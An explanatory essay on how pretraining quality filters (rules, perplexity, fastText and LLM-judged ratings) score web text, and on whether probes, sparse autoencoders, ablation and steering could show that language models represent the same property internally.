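# Do language models represent text quality internally the way pretraining filters do?

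## What would it mean for a model to represent text quality?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train such models mostly on web pages, and before training they score the pages for quality and throw most of them away. A quality filter is any rule or model that produces such scores. The trained model computes internal states for every text it processes, and those states contain much information about the text. It is an open question whether the states represent something like quality and, if so, whether it is the same property the filters score.

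The awkward word here is "quality". Here are three invented passages of the kind a web crawler collects.

> Basalt is a dark, fine-grained rock that forms when lava cools quickly at the surface. It underlies most of the ocean floor. Silica makes up about 70% of its mass.

> We use cookies to improve your experience on our site. By clicking "Accept", you agree to our use of cookies. You can change your settings at any time.

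> Looking for cheap basalt tiles? Our cheap basalt tiles are the best cheap basalt tiles online. Basalt tiles resist frost. Buy cheap basalt tiles today!

Most people would rank the encyclopedic paragraph highest, but its last sentence is false (the true figure is about half), so someone who scored only correctness might prefer the cookie notice, which is fluent and contains no errors. However, near-copies of the notice appear on a vast number of sites, and a model learns almost nothing from the thousandth copy. Text like this, which recurs across pages and has little content of its own, is called boilerplate. The tile page is spam because its writer was trying to get clicks and search rankings rather than inform readers, though it still contains a true and mildly useful fact about frost. Usefulness for training is a separate criterion, since a model that never saw spam would struggle to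 recognise it.

Developers' definitions of quality cover all of these meanings. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for selecting training data, has a language model grade each text from 0 to 3 on nine dimensions, including writing, coherence, knowledge, educational value and safety. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) uses eleven dimensions and separates fluency from both factual correctness and difficulty. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), the instructions to the annotating model call for text that is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. The basalt paragraph would do well on writing and badly on accuracy, and any single score has to weigh one against the other. *Dolma* (2024), the documentation of an open training corpus, objects in a footnote to the term "quality filter" because filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". "Low-quality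 text" therefore has a definite meaning only relative to a named filter or rater.

### Why most of the web never reaches the model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The 32-billion-parameter model in the openly documented *Olmo 3* family (2025) processed 5.5 trillion tokens during pretraining.

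Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web and shares the archive for free. Its crawl of 7 to 20 August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). *Olmo 3* started from 104 such crawls, with 252.6 billion documents. Hand-written rules about spam addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality. The developers sorted them into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, and sampled more from the higher tiers. One example of their sampling scheme drops the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times.

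Developers filter pretraining text partly to save computation, since every token takes computation to train on and repeated text brings quickly diminishing returns. They also filter to improve the model's performance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that favouring the documents its classifier scored highly improved the model's predictions on a range of other text.

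Pretraining filters also discard text for reasons other than low quality, such as its language. In a sample from a 2025 crawl, *FLUX* (2026) found that language identification alone removed 81% of the tokens, while 8.8% survived every filter. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) dropped around half of the documents for not being English, then 24% of the remainder for insufficient quality. An internal signal that separated kept pages from discarded ones might therefore mostly indicate whether a page is in English.

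### Hidden states and the tools for reading them

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, then updates these lists through a series of layers, partly using information from earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, written *h*, and contains thousands of numbers in current models. The hidden states at the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token. Because each position can draw on earlier ones, the hidden state at a passage's final token can reflect the whole passage.

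A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts some property from hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. To probe for quality, a researcher would run the model on thousands of documents with known filter scores, save the hidden state at the last token from one layer, and choose the weights *w* and constant *b* so that the output matches the scores as closely as possible. If the probe also predicts the scores of documents that weren't used in the fitting, the filter's score is decodable from that layer. The weights *w* also define a direction in the space of hidden states along which the predicted score rises.

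Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, followed roughly this recipe for 113 yes-or-no properties in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and got their best results at layer 20. This fits a common rule of thumb, described in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), that the middle layers hold the most information because the early ones are still processing the input and the late ones are already preparing the output. Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and compare the results.

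A probe can find only what the researcher already has labels for. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write this as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

where *x* is the vector of internal activity, *b* a constant vector, each *dᵢ* a direction in the dictionary, and *fᵢ*(*x*) the strength with which item *i* is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity, so that most of the *fᵢ* are zero for any given text. The items are called features. Researchers inspect the texts on which a feature is active and describe it afterwards, so a feature for cookie notices could turn up without anyone having asked for it.

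Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features because single neurons are hard to interpret. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features and found many of these far easier to describe. However, sparse autoencoders have been disappointing as detectors. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes built on sparse autoencoder features to a set of ordinary probing methods, performance fell slightly on average. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to looking for properties nobody thought to label than to detecting known ones more accurately.

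### Three claims

"The model represents quality" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

1. Quality is decodable: a probe can recover a named filter's score from the hidden states.
2. The decoded quantity agrees with the filter's score even after allowing for topic, format and length.
3. The model uses the decoded quantity when it predicts the next token.

Each is stronger than the one before, though use does not strictly require agreement. For example, a model could rely heavily on an internal spam signal that matched no existing filter.

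The philosophy paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together suffice for a system's state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first condition alone is very easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but on Yetman's account the map does not represent the ink, because its user does nothing related to ink. Decoding a filter's score from a model's hidden states shows only that the first condition is met. The model might carry information about the score without representing it.

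A quality filter that scores only the text computes its score from the same words the model receives. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation fully preserves its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. So it would be surprising if no probe could recover the filter's score from the model's representations. It is more informative to find out how simple a probe can be and still recover the score, and how much of the score it can recover after controlling for the obvious correlates.

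### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading information already present in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with a control task, using probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early pretrained language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one did nearly as well on labels with no linguistic content. This is the main argument for linear probes, although they would miss a property that a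 model stores in a nonlinear form.

A control that assigns random tags to words does not carry over directly to scores for whole documents. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt it. Its probe might have exploited a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. A similar control for quality would shuffle filter scores among documents of the same topic, format and length. A probe that did equally well on the shuffled scores would be responding only to those properties.

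Text length is an especially likely confounder. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) probed sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text, for the number of propositions the text contains. Token count correlated at 0.81 with the true number, better than two of the three probes. With length held constant, the probes still correlated with the true number at 0.40 to 0.49, whereas token count had no predictive value. Raw correlations alone would therefore have misled a researcher about which measure was informative.

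*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the same worry into the rule that a hidden-state probe is evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it beats a classifier built on surface features such as length, domain and keywords. This rule is hard to satisfy on the passages above, because the word "cookies" is enough to identify one of them and the word "cheap" another. When the target is a filter's score, a surface classifier rich enough to copy the filter would match the score exactly, so no probe could beat it. The fair comparison is with a classifier limited to a few named properties, which is why the agreement claim names topic, format and length.

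Passing these controls would still not show that the model uses the property, because models can encode properties they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on the simplest network still identified tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training data mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy in a related comparison fell to about 60% when the vectors were initialized randomly.

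To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. One method is ablation, which removes a direction or feature from the hidden states and lets the computation continue. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation to study a probe for truth in a version of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to it. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Somewhat longer lists shared 16, and removing those 16 flipped the answer on 13% of statements. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The overlap between the lists was far above chance, but most of what the probe read did not drive the answer.

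A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, and removing it did not reduce accuracy, while cutting the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions showed that the depth and distance directions take part in computing that link, so the null result did not establish that depth was unused. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because the information may survive elsewhere in the state, where a newly fitted probe could find it.

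Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction, often a probe's *w*, to the hidden states and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that steering with probe directions has often worked, but there are exceptions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as that between a category and its members could be decoded linearly in all four models it tested. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions only weakly controlled the predicted words. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will damage the output, so the effect has to exceed that of a random vector of the same size while the text stays coherent. A direction that passes these tests can change the output, but it may not do so in ordinary operation.

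A convincing case that a model represents quality would probably combine steering and ablation. Steering toward the low end of the scale partway through the basalt paragraph should make the continuation more like the tile page, not just worse. Ablating the direction while the model processes the tile page should make the next occurrence of "cheap basalt tiles" harder to predict, and should harm the model's predictions on the encyclopedic paragraph much less.

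## How do pretraining filters score a document?

Quality filters differ in what they compute from the text and in the inputs they need beforehand. Some need only a few thresholds, while others need a sample of good writing or several hundred thousand ratings from a language model. One filter may be a rule that counts punctuation marks and another a classifier that imitates ratings of educational value, so there is little reason to expect a single signal inside a model to match both.

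### Hand-written rules

Rules are the oldest filters still in general use. Many later pipelines borrow them from the corpora C4, which Google built for its T5 models, and MassiveText, which DeepMind used to train Gopher. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used both sets of rules to build FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

C4's rules drop any line that mentions JavaScript, contains a statement about cookie policy or terms of use, or doesn't end in a punctuation mark. They drop the whole page if it is very short or contains a curly bracket (a sign of code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a word from a list of bad words. MassiveText's rules rely more on counts. They check how many words a document has, how much of it repeats, and whether it contains stop words, which are function words such as "the" and "of" that are common in ordinary prose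 but rare in a list of product names.

Rules need no labelled documents, but someone has to set the thresholds. Earlier developers mostly did this by looking at data. Penedo and colleagues had a more systematic method, which started from a surprise. When they removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, the text that survived from a 2013 crawl turned out worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. This gave them a bad version of the crawl to compare with a better one, which they had deduplicated on its own. They computed over 50 statistics on both versions, looked for the ones whose distributions differed, and ended up with 16 candidate rules. They then trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on text filtered by each rule and compared benchmark scores. They adopted three of the rules, which drop a document if:

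- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (this removes about 10% of tokens);
- at least 10% of its characters sit in duplicated lines (about 12%);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (about 4%).

Together, these filters removed around 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. C4's punctuation rule was left out because it alone would have removed around 30% of tokens.

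Rules like these can go badly wrong on text that doesn't look like prose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection built the training data for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's developers checked what the standard MassiveText thresholds would have done to the web pages on mathematics, code and science that they eventually kept. The thresholds would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each domain. The developers therefore separated technical pages first and searched for different rules in each domain, ranking candidates by

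efficiency = (average quality after the rule − average quality before) / fraction of tokens removed

Deleting documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The quality numbers in this formula came from a language model that graded a sample of documents from 0 to 4. So even some rules in use in 2026 depend indirectly on a language model's judgement.

### Perplexity under a reference model

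Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) )

where *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A perplexity filter runs a reference model over each document and keeps the documents with low values.

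This method needs no labels either, but someone has to choose what the reference model trains on, and that text becomes the standard. The cc_net pipeline, which produced the CC-100 corpus, used an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the same few words in its training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used a small neural model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers.

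Predictable text is not necessarily good text. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, claim that perplexity filters keep text that lacks context or repeats common phrases, and reject informative text on niche topics. They scored C4 with T5 models of five sizes and printed some documents with their percentiles, where a high percentile means low perplexity.

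The printed cases support the claim about niche topics well. A short, clear description of the Disknet, a networking device for the Amiga home computer, ranked in the bottom 4% under all five models. So did a notice about a photographic exhibition on the Adyar river in Chennai. The claim about context also has decent support. A few lines that read like a fragment of a love song, with no surrounding text, ranked between the 86th and 98th percentiles.

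The paper's own examples of repetitive text are weaker. A garbled bibliography and a game server's error log ranked between the 12th and 69th percentiles, so a strict filter would have dropped both. The appendix has a better example, though the paper uses it for another purpose. A plumber's sales page that keeps repeating "Plumber Leopold" ranked between the 71st and 95th percentiles.

### Resemblance to chosen text

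GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit apart from raw web text. The classifier's score measures how much a page resembles the chosen examples. Most later classifier-based quality filters build on this idea and differ mainly in their choice of examples.

The best-known successor comes from DataComp-LM, or DCLM, a benchmark in which researchers filter the same pool of web text and train models by the same recipe. Li and colleagues built its baseline filter with fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier. It learns a vector *v* for every word and every pair of adjacent words, averages the vectors over a document, and applies a linear classifier to the average:

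P(high quality) = σ( *w* · (1/*n*) Σ *v* + *b* )

Here *n* is the number of words and pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Word order matters only within a pair, so the score depends on little more than vocabulary and short phrases.

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. The negatives were a random sample of web pages that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from highly rated posts in a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that text of this kind is unlike encyclopedias and books.

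The choice of positives made a big difference. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of documents under different versions of the classifier, and compared their average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. The models scored 41.0 with instructions and explanations as positives, 37.5 with a mix like GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Keeping more documents lowered the score from 41.0 to 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

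Li and colleagues also compared families of filter using smaller models, with 1.4 billion parameters. Rules alone scored 27.5, perplexity filtering 29.0 and fastText 30.2. Selecting pages by PageRank, the link-based score behind Google's original search engine, scored 26.1, which is worse than not selecting at all. I find it striking that a classifier as crude as fastText won. However, the team says it could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, so I would not read much into gaps of a few tenths.

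### Ratings from a language model

A developer can also have a language model rate pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding a point for each criterion a page met. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also contains advertisements. The third point requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth requires outstanding material for teaching children. The prompt focuses on school-level knowledge because Llama might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The criteria don't include whether the text is true.

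Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 15 trillion tokens would have cost far too much, so a cheaper model learned to imitate the ratings:

1. A small embedding model, with its weights frozen, turned each rated page into a vector.
2. A linear regression learned to predict Llama's rating from the vector, using 410,000 pages.
3. The developers rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept pages with 3 or more.

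This is in effect a linear probe on an embedding model. On 50,000 held-out pages, it reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed pages and false alarms, of 82% against Llama's ratings. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 processors, and filtering left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the dataset. Models trained on these tokens did better on knowledge benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb, scoring 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) disputes that such classifiers select for educational value alone.

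Ask-LLM, the method Sachdeva and colleagues propose, has no imitation step. A prompted model reads every document and answers whether it contains informative signal for pretraining. The prompt describes an informative text as well formatted, with some usable knowledge of the world and no harmful content, and offers the answers "yes" and "no". The score is

score = P("yes" | prompt containing the document)

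which is the probability the model gives to "yes" as its next token. This yields a continuous ranking from a yes-or-no question. Sachdeva and colleagues observed that numerical grades were poorly calibrated unless the prompt spelled out detailed criteria.

To test the method, they trained T5-Large (800 million parameters) on selected tenths of C4. Every run processed 524 billion tokens, so a model trained on a tenth of the corpus saw each document about 28 times. "Effective size" below is the estimated size of a model that would perform equally well after training on all of C4.

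| Training text | Effective size | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800 million | 40.7 |
| Random 10% | 713 million | 41.8 |
| 10% with lowest perplexity (T5-Small) | 301 million | 36.8 |
| Top 10%, classifier for Wikipedia and books | 797 million | 40.5 |
| Top 10%, Ask-LLM (Gemma-7B) | 1.5 billion | 44.2 |

Training on documents selected by Ask-LLM worked better than training on the full corpus, while perplexity filtering did much worse than picking documents at random. In DCLM, Li and colleagues found the opposite order, with perplexity filtering scoring 29.0 and Ask-LLM 28.6. The studies differ in many ways, including the type of model they trained, but the reference models seem the most likely explanation, though neither study tested this directly. The first study's reference model, T5, learned from C4 itself, so its perplexity mostly measures how typical a page is of the web. DCLM's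 learned from Wikipedia, books and papers, which makes its perplexity closer to a measure of how much a page resembles edited prose.

The Ask-LLM score also depends heavily on which model is the judge. Sachdeva and colleagues gave the same prompt to six models and compared their rankings of 500,000 documents. The rank correlations between judges ran from −0.11 to 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even so, different judges often selected data about equally good for training. Correlations between Ask-LLM and perplexity were all close to zero. Large judges also make odd mistakes. The largest one ranked a page containing only one journal reference, in three citation styles, above 99.9% of the corpus.

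In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of texts instead of judging each text alone. They asked which had the better writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise. In a test with only ten documents, style rankings based on comparisons correlated at 0.79 with the researchers' own ranking, while rankings based on grades from 1 to 10 correlated at 0.61.

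They collected judgements on 250,000 pairs per criterion, presenting each pair in both orders because language models tend to favour a position. To turn comparisons into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(B beats A) = σ(*s*_B − *s*_A)

where *s* is a text's rating. A text rated one point above another should win about 73% of the time, and one rated two points above should win about 88%. A 1.3-billion-parameter language model with four linear outputs learned to predict the ratings, one output per criterion, and agreed with over 93% of held-out judgements.

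Wettig and colleagues then sampled documents with probability proportional to exp(*s*/τ), where a higher τ makes low-rated documents more likely to be chosen. They preferred τ = 2, which makes a document rated two points higher about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Taking only the highest-rated documents produced models that excelled at some tasks and did poorly on others. Educational value was the most useful criterion, improving average task performance by 1.8% over random selection, about as much as training for 50% longer. Selecting for writing style gave the best perplexity on held-out text but improved task performance little. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on which of the four ratings it tracks.

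### The effect on training

None of these filters measures what happens when a model trains on the document. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, start from that effect. They give each document *x*ₙ a weight γₙ in the training loss and look for the weights that make a target loss *J* fall fastest over the whole of training:

minimise Σₜ *J*(θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ Σₙ γₙ ℓ(*x*ₙ, θₜ)

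Here θₜ stands for the model's parameters at step *t*, η for the step size, and ℓ for the loss on one document. *J* is the loss on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instructions and responses.

A result from control theory says which documents should receive weight, namely those with a high value of

Σₜ λₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(*x*ₙ, θₜ)

The vector λ summarises how a small change in the parameters at each step would affect the target loss from then on. If a document's gradient lines up with λ, training on that document moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on LIMA.

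Solving for the weights means running training forwards and then backwards, so Gu and colleagues did it only for a small proxy set, with a small model. They then trained another language model, with around 125 million parameters, to predict the weights from the text:

score(*x*) = *w* · *h̄*(*x*) + *b*

where *h̄*(*x*) is the average of the model's final hidden states over all tokens. The equation is that of a linear probe, but training adjusted the model together with *w* and *b*, so a good fit wouldn't show that the score was in the hidden states to begin with. Selecting by these scores roughly doubled the speed of pretraining for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. "Quality" in this method means usefulness for predicting good answers to instructions, which is fairly close to what DCLM's classifier rewards by a much cheaper route.

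### Three passages, many verdicts

The basalt paragraph, the cookie notice and the tile page from the start of the previous section show how much these methods differ. The entries below are predictions based on each filter's design, assuming each passage is typical of a longer page.

| Filter | Basalt paragraph | Cookie notice | Tile page |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 and MassiveText rules | Keep | Drop (cookie rule) | Drop if repeated phrases count |
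| Perplexity, n-gram model of Wikipedia | Keep | Middling | Drop |
| Perplexity, neural model of the web | Uncertain | Keep | Keep |
| DCLM fastText | Fairly high | Low | Low |
| FineWeb-Edu | About 3 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Ask-LLM, small judge | Uncertain | Low | Fairly high |
| Ask-LLM, large judge | High | Low | Low |
| QuRating | High on all four | Beats the tile page on style | Beats the notice on facts |
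| Optimal-control scorer | Probably high | Low | Uncertain |

The false figure for silica makes almost no difference to any of the scores. It affects only one or two tokens in the perplexity calculation, and fastText cannot detect that 70% is wrong. QuRating's prompt rewards specific facts, so the figure could even raise the paragraph's score. A large Ask-LLM judge might detect the error because its prompt mentions usable knowledge, but the prompt doesn't require it to check facts.

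A filter that reads one document at a time can recognise a cookie notice only by its wording, because it can't count the copies on other pages. Pipelines remove most boilerplate before scoring by extracting the main text from each page and removing duplicates. Penedo and colleagues found that C4's rule about policy statements removed less than 0.5% of tokens by the time they applied it.

The filters' results differ most on the tile page. The phrase "cheap basalt tiles" makes up 12 of its 25 words, so a cap on repeated phrases would catch it, though a rule about duplicated lines would not. An n-gram model trained on Wikipedia assigns the phrase about the same probability the fourth time as the first. A neural model that can use the earlier text as context will assign the later repetitions a high probability, which lowers its perplexity.

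Sachdeva and colleagues' appendix has two real pages of this kind, the plumber's page and a sales pitch for display stands. Perplexity filters placed them between the 64th and 95th percentiles. The smallest Ask-LLM judge put them at the 86th and 62nd percentiles, and the largest at the 20th and 7th. Some developers restrict the judge's scores through its instructions. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, calibrated the rating instructions so that advertising and search-engine bait would always score below 3.

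### What current pipelines use

The older methods survive mostly as stages in newer pipelines or as the basis for newer methods. *FLUX* describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous in their core design and says they rely heavily on general rules. Many pipelines add a learned classifier, often fastText because it takes little compute to run. MoganBert-TR's developers chained C4 and Gopher rules with a fastText model that imitates a language model's ratings. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second fastText model trained partly on pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists FineWeb-Edu among its sources. Google used a variant of Ask-LLM to reduce low-quality text in Gemma 3's training data.

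Researchers who study the web as training data also treat these classifiers as standard measures of quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores pages with ten fastText models from DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, GneissWeb and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. It defines quality as "predicted usefulness for pretraining", as scored by a classifier.

Reflection's pipeline for Beam is one of the most recent with detailed numbers. Reflection trained its own classifier because DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's agreed only weakly with its hand-picked examples. A strong language model labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, and a small classifier was trained on the labels. Reflection then sorted English pages into twenty tiers by score and kept the top nine, repeating the better tiers up to about twice. In its tests, training on data selected by DCLM's classifier instead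 took about 1.35 times as much computation to reach the same loss on general web text.

| Pipeline | Starting text | Tokens at start | Tokens kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Raw Common Crawl text | 240 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | English text after basic rules | 36 trillion | 15 trillion | 42% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 9% |
| Beam, English web | English pages after removal of exact copies | 101 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 7% |

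The shares aren't directly comparable, because they are measured from a different starting stage in each pipeline. Within Beam's pipeline, removing near-duplicates cut the English text from 101 to 47 trillion tokens, rules cut it to 15 trillion, and the classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Deduplication and rules together removed about ten times as much text as the classifier. Much of the crudest spam and boilerplate is already gone when the classifier runs, so it mostly separates passable pages from better ones. A probe fitted to classifier scores on such a corpus would learn that distinction, which may have little to do with recognising spam.

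## What do the filters' scores measure?

A classifier-based quality filter learns from a reference set of good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the usual view that the filter's score measures resemblance to this set, and found little support for it. The reasoning behind that view is that developers would train on text like the reference set if they had enough of it, so they look for the closest substitute on the web.

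### A paradox about the reference set

They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, with five different reference sets. These included OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers from GPT models), KnowledgePile (a million documents with specialist knowledge), the instructions and explanations that DCLM uses, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that was also their main benchmark. For each reference set they took the same steps:

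1. Turn documents into vectors of 384 numbers with a small embedding model.
2. Fit a logistic regression that separates reference documents from web documents.
3. Keep the top-scoring fraction *k* of the web documents.
4. Train a 350-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens of the kept text, without repeating any.
5. Measure the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference set. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower means better prediction.

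Stricter filtering generally raised benchmark accuracy, except with a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. Loss on the reference set followed a U-shaped curve for every set except ARC-Easy, falling at first and then rising as the filter got stricter. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, this loss should have kept falling. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text, even though their benchmark accuracy had improved.

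A standard identity connects the loss to resemblance:

loss on reference set = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ training text)

The first term is the unpredictability of the reference text, which no filter can change. The second measures how far the training text's distribution is from the reference set's. If the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, a rising loss means the filtered text is moving away from the reference set. A model with 350 million parameters won't have done that, so the rise alone is only suggestive evidence of such a shift.

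A comparison with importance sampling strengthens the case. This method tries to select web text whose distribution matches the reference set, without favoring text for being unlike the rest of the web. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on importance-sampled text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on filtered text, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. So the corpus contained text that resembled OpenOrca more closely than the filtered text did, but that text was less useful for the benchmark.

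### Distance from the ordinary web

Nait Saada and colleagues explain the paradox by looking at what an ideal classifier computes. If training uses equal numbers of reference and web documents, the score is

*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_ref and *p*_web are the probabilities of document *x* under the two distributions. This score rises with the ratio *r*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / *p*_web(*x*). A document can score highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

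In an invented example, plain explanatory prose makes up 30% of a reference set and 10% of the web, while numbered step-by-step solutions make up 3% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. The ratio of reference share to web share is 3 for the prose and 300 for the solutions. A strict filter based on this ratio keeps the solutions first, although the reference set contains ten times as much prose, and a model trained on the filtered text will predict most of the reference set badly.

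In symbols, the kept text has the distribution *w*(*x*) *p*_ref(*x*), where *w*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*r*(*x*) if *r*(*x*) is above the filter's threshold and is zero otherwise. The filter therefore gives zero weight to any part of its own reference set that looks too much like the ordinary web.

To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score and measured the loss on each. As filtering got stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom one. Averaging the loss over all ten groups gave the U-shaped curve. The higher-scoring groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its accuracy on ARC-Easy, but fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not.

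They think that the web contains a lot of noise, so reference documents that resemble it are probably the worse ones, and that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. This seems right, but the ratio can't distinguish noisy text from text that is merely common. It also picks up accidental differences between the two sets. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to score short documents higher. Changing which OpenOrca documents it trained on did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the team matched the lengths of the web documents to those of the reference set. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) lists long-form text among the things that earlier papers have meant by quality, which is roughly the opposite of what this classifier favored.

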